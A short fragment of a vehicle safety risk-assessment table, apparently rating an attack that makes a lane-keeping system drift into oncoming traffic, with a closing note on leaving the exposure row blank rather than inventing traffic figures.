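| Feasibility | Medium, assuming public software and one month's work by an expert |
| Judgement and who made it | Unacceptable, because the next lane carries oncoming traffic and drivers would have about a second to react; safety team, 1 December 2026 |
| Not tested | Night, rain, bends, a real vehicle, later software versions |
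| What would change the judgement | A departure rate below a limit fixed in advance, measured against new patterns computed for the repaired system |

The exposure row assumes that conditions every day resemble those tested. The tester should leave the row blank if nobody knows how many affected cars use the road, because an invented traffic figure would make the expected number of departures look measured.
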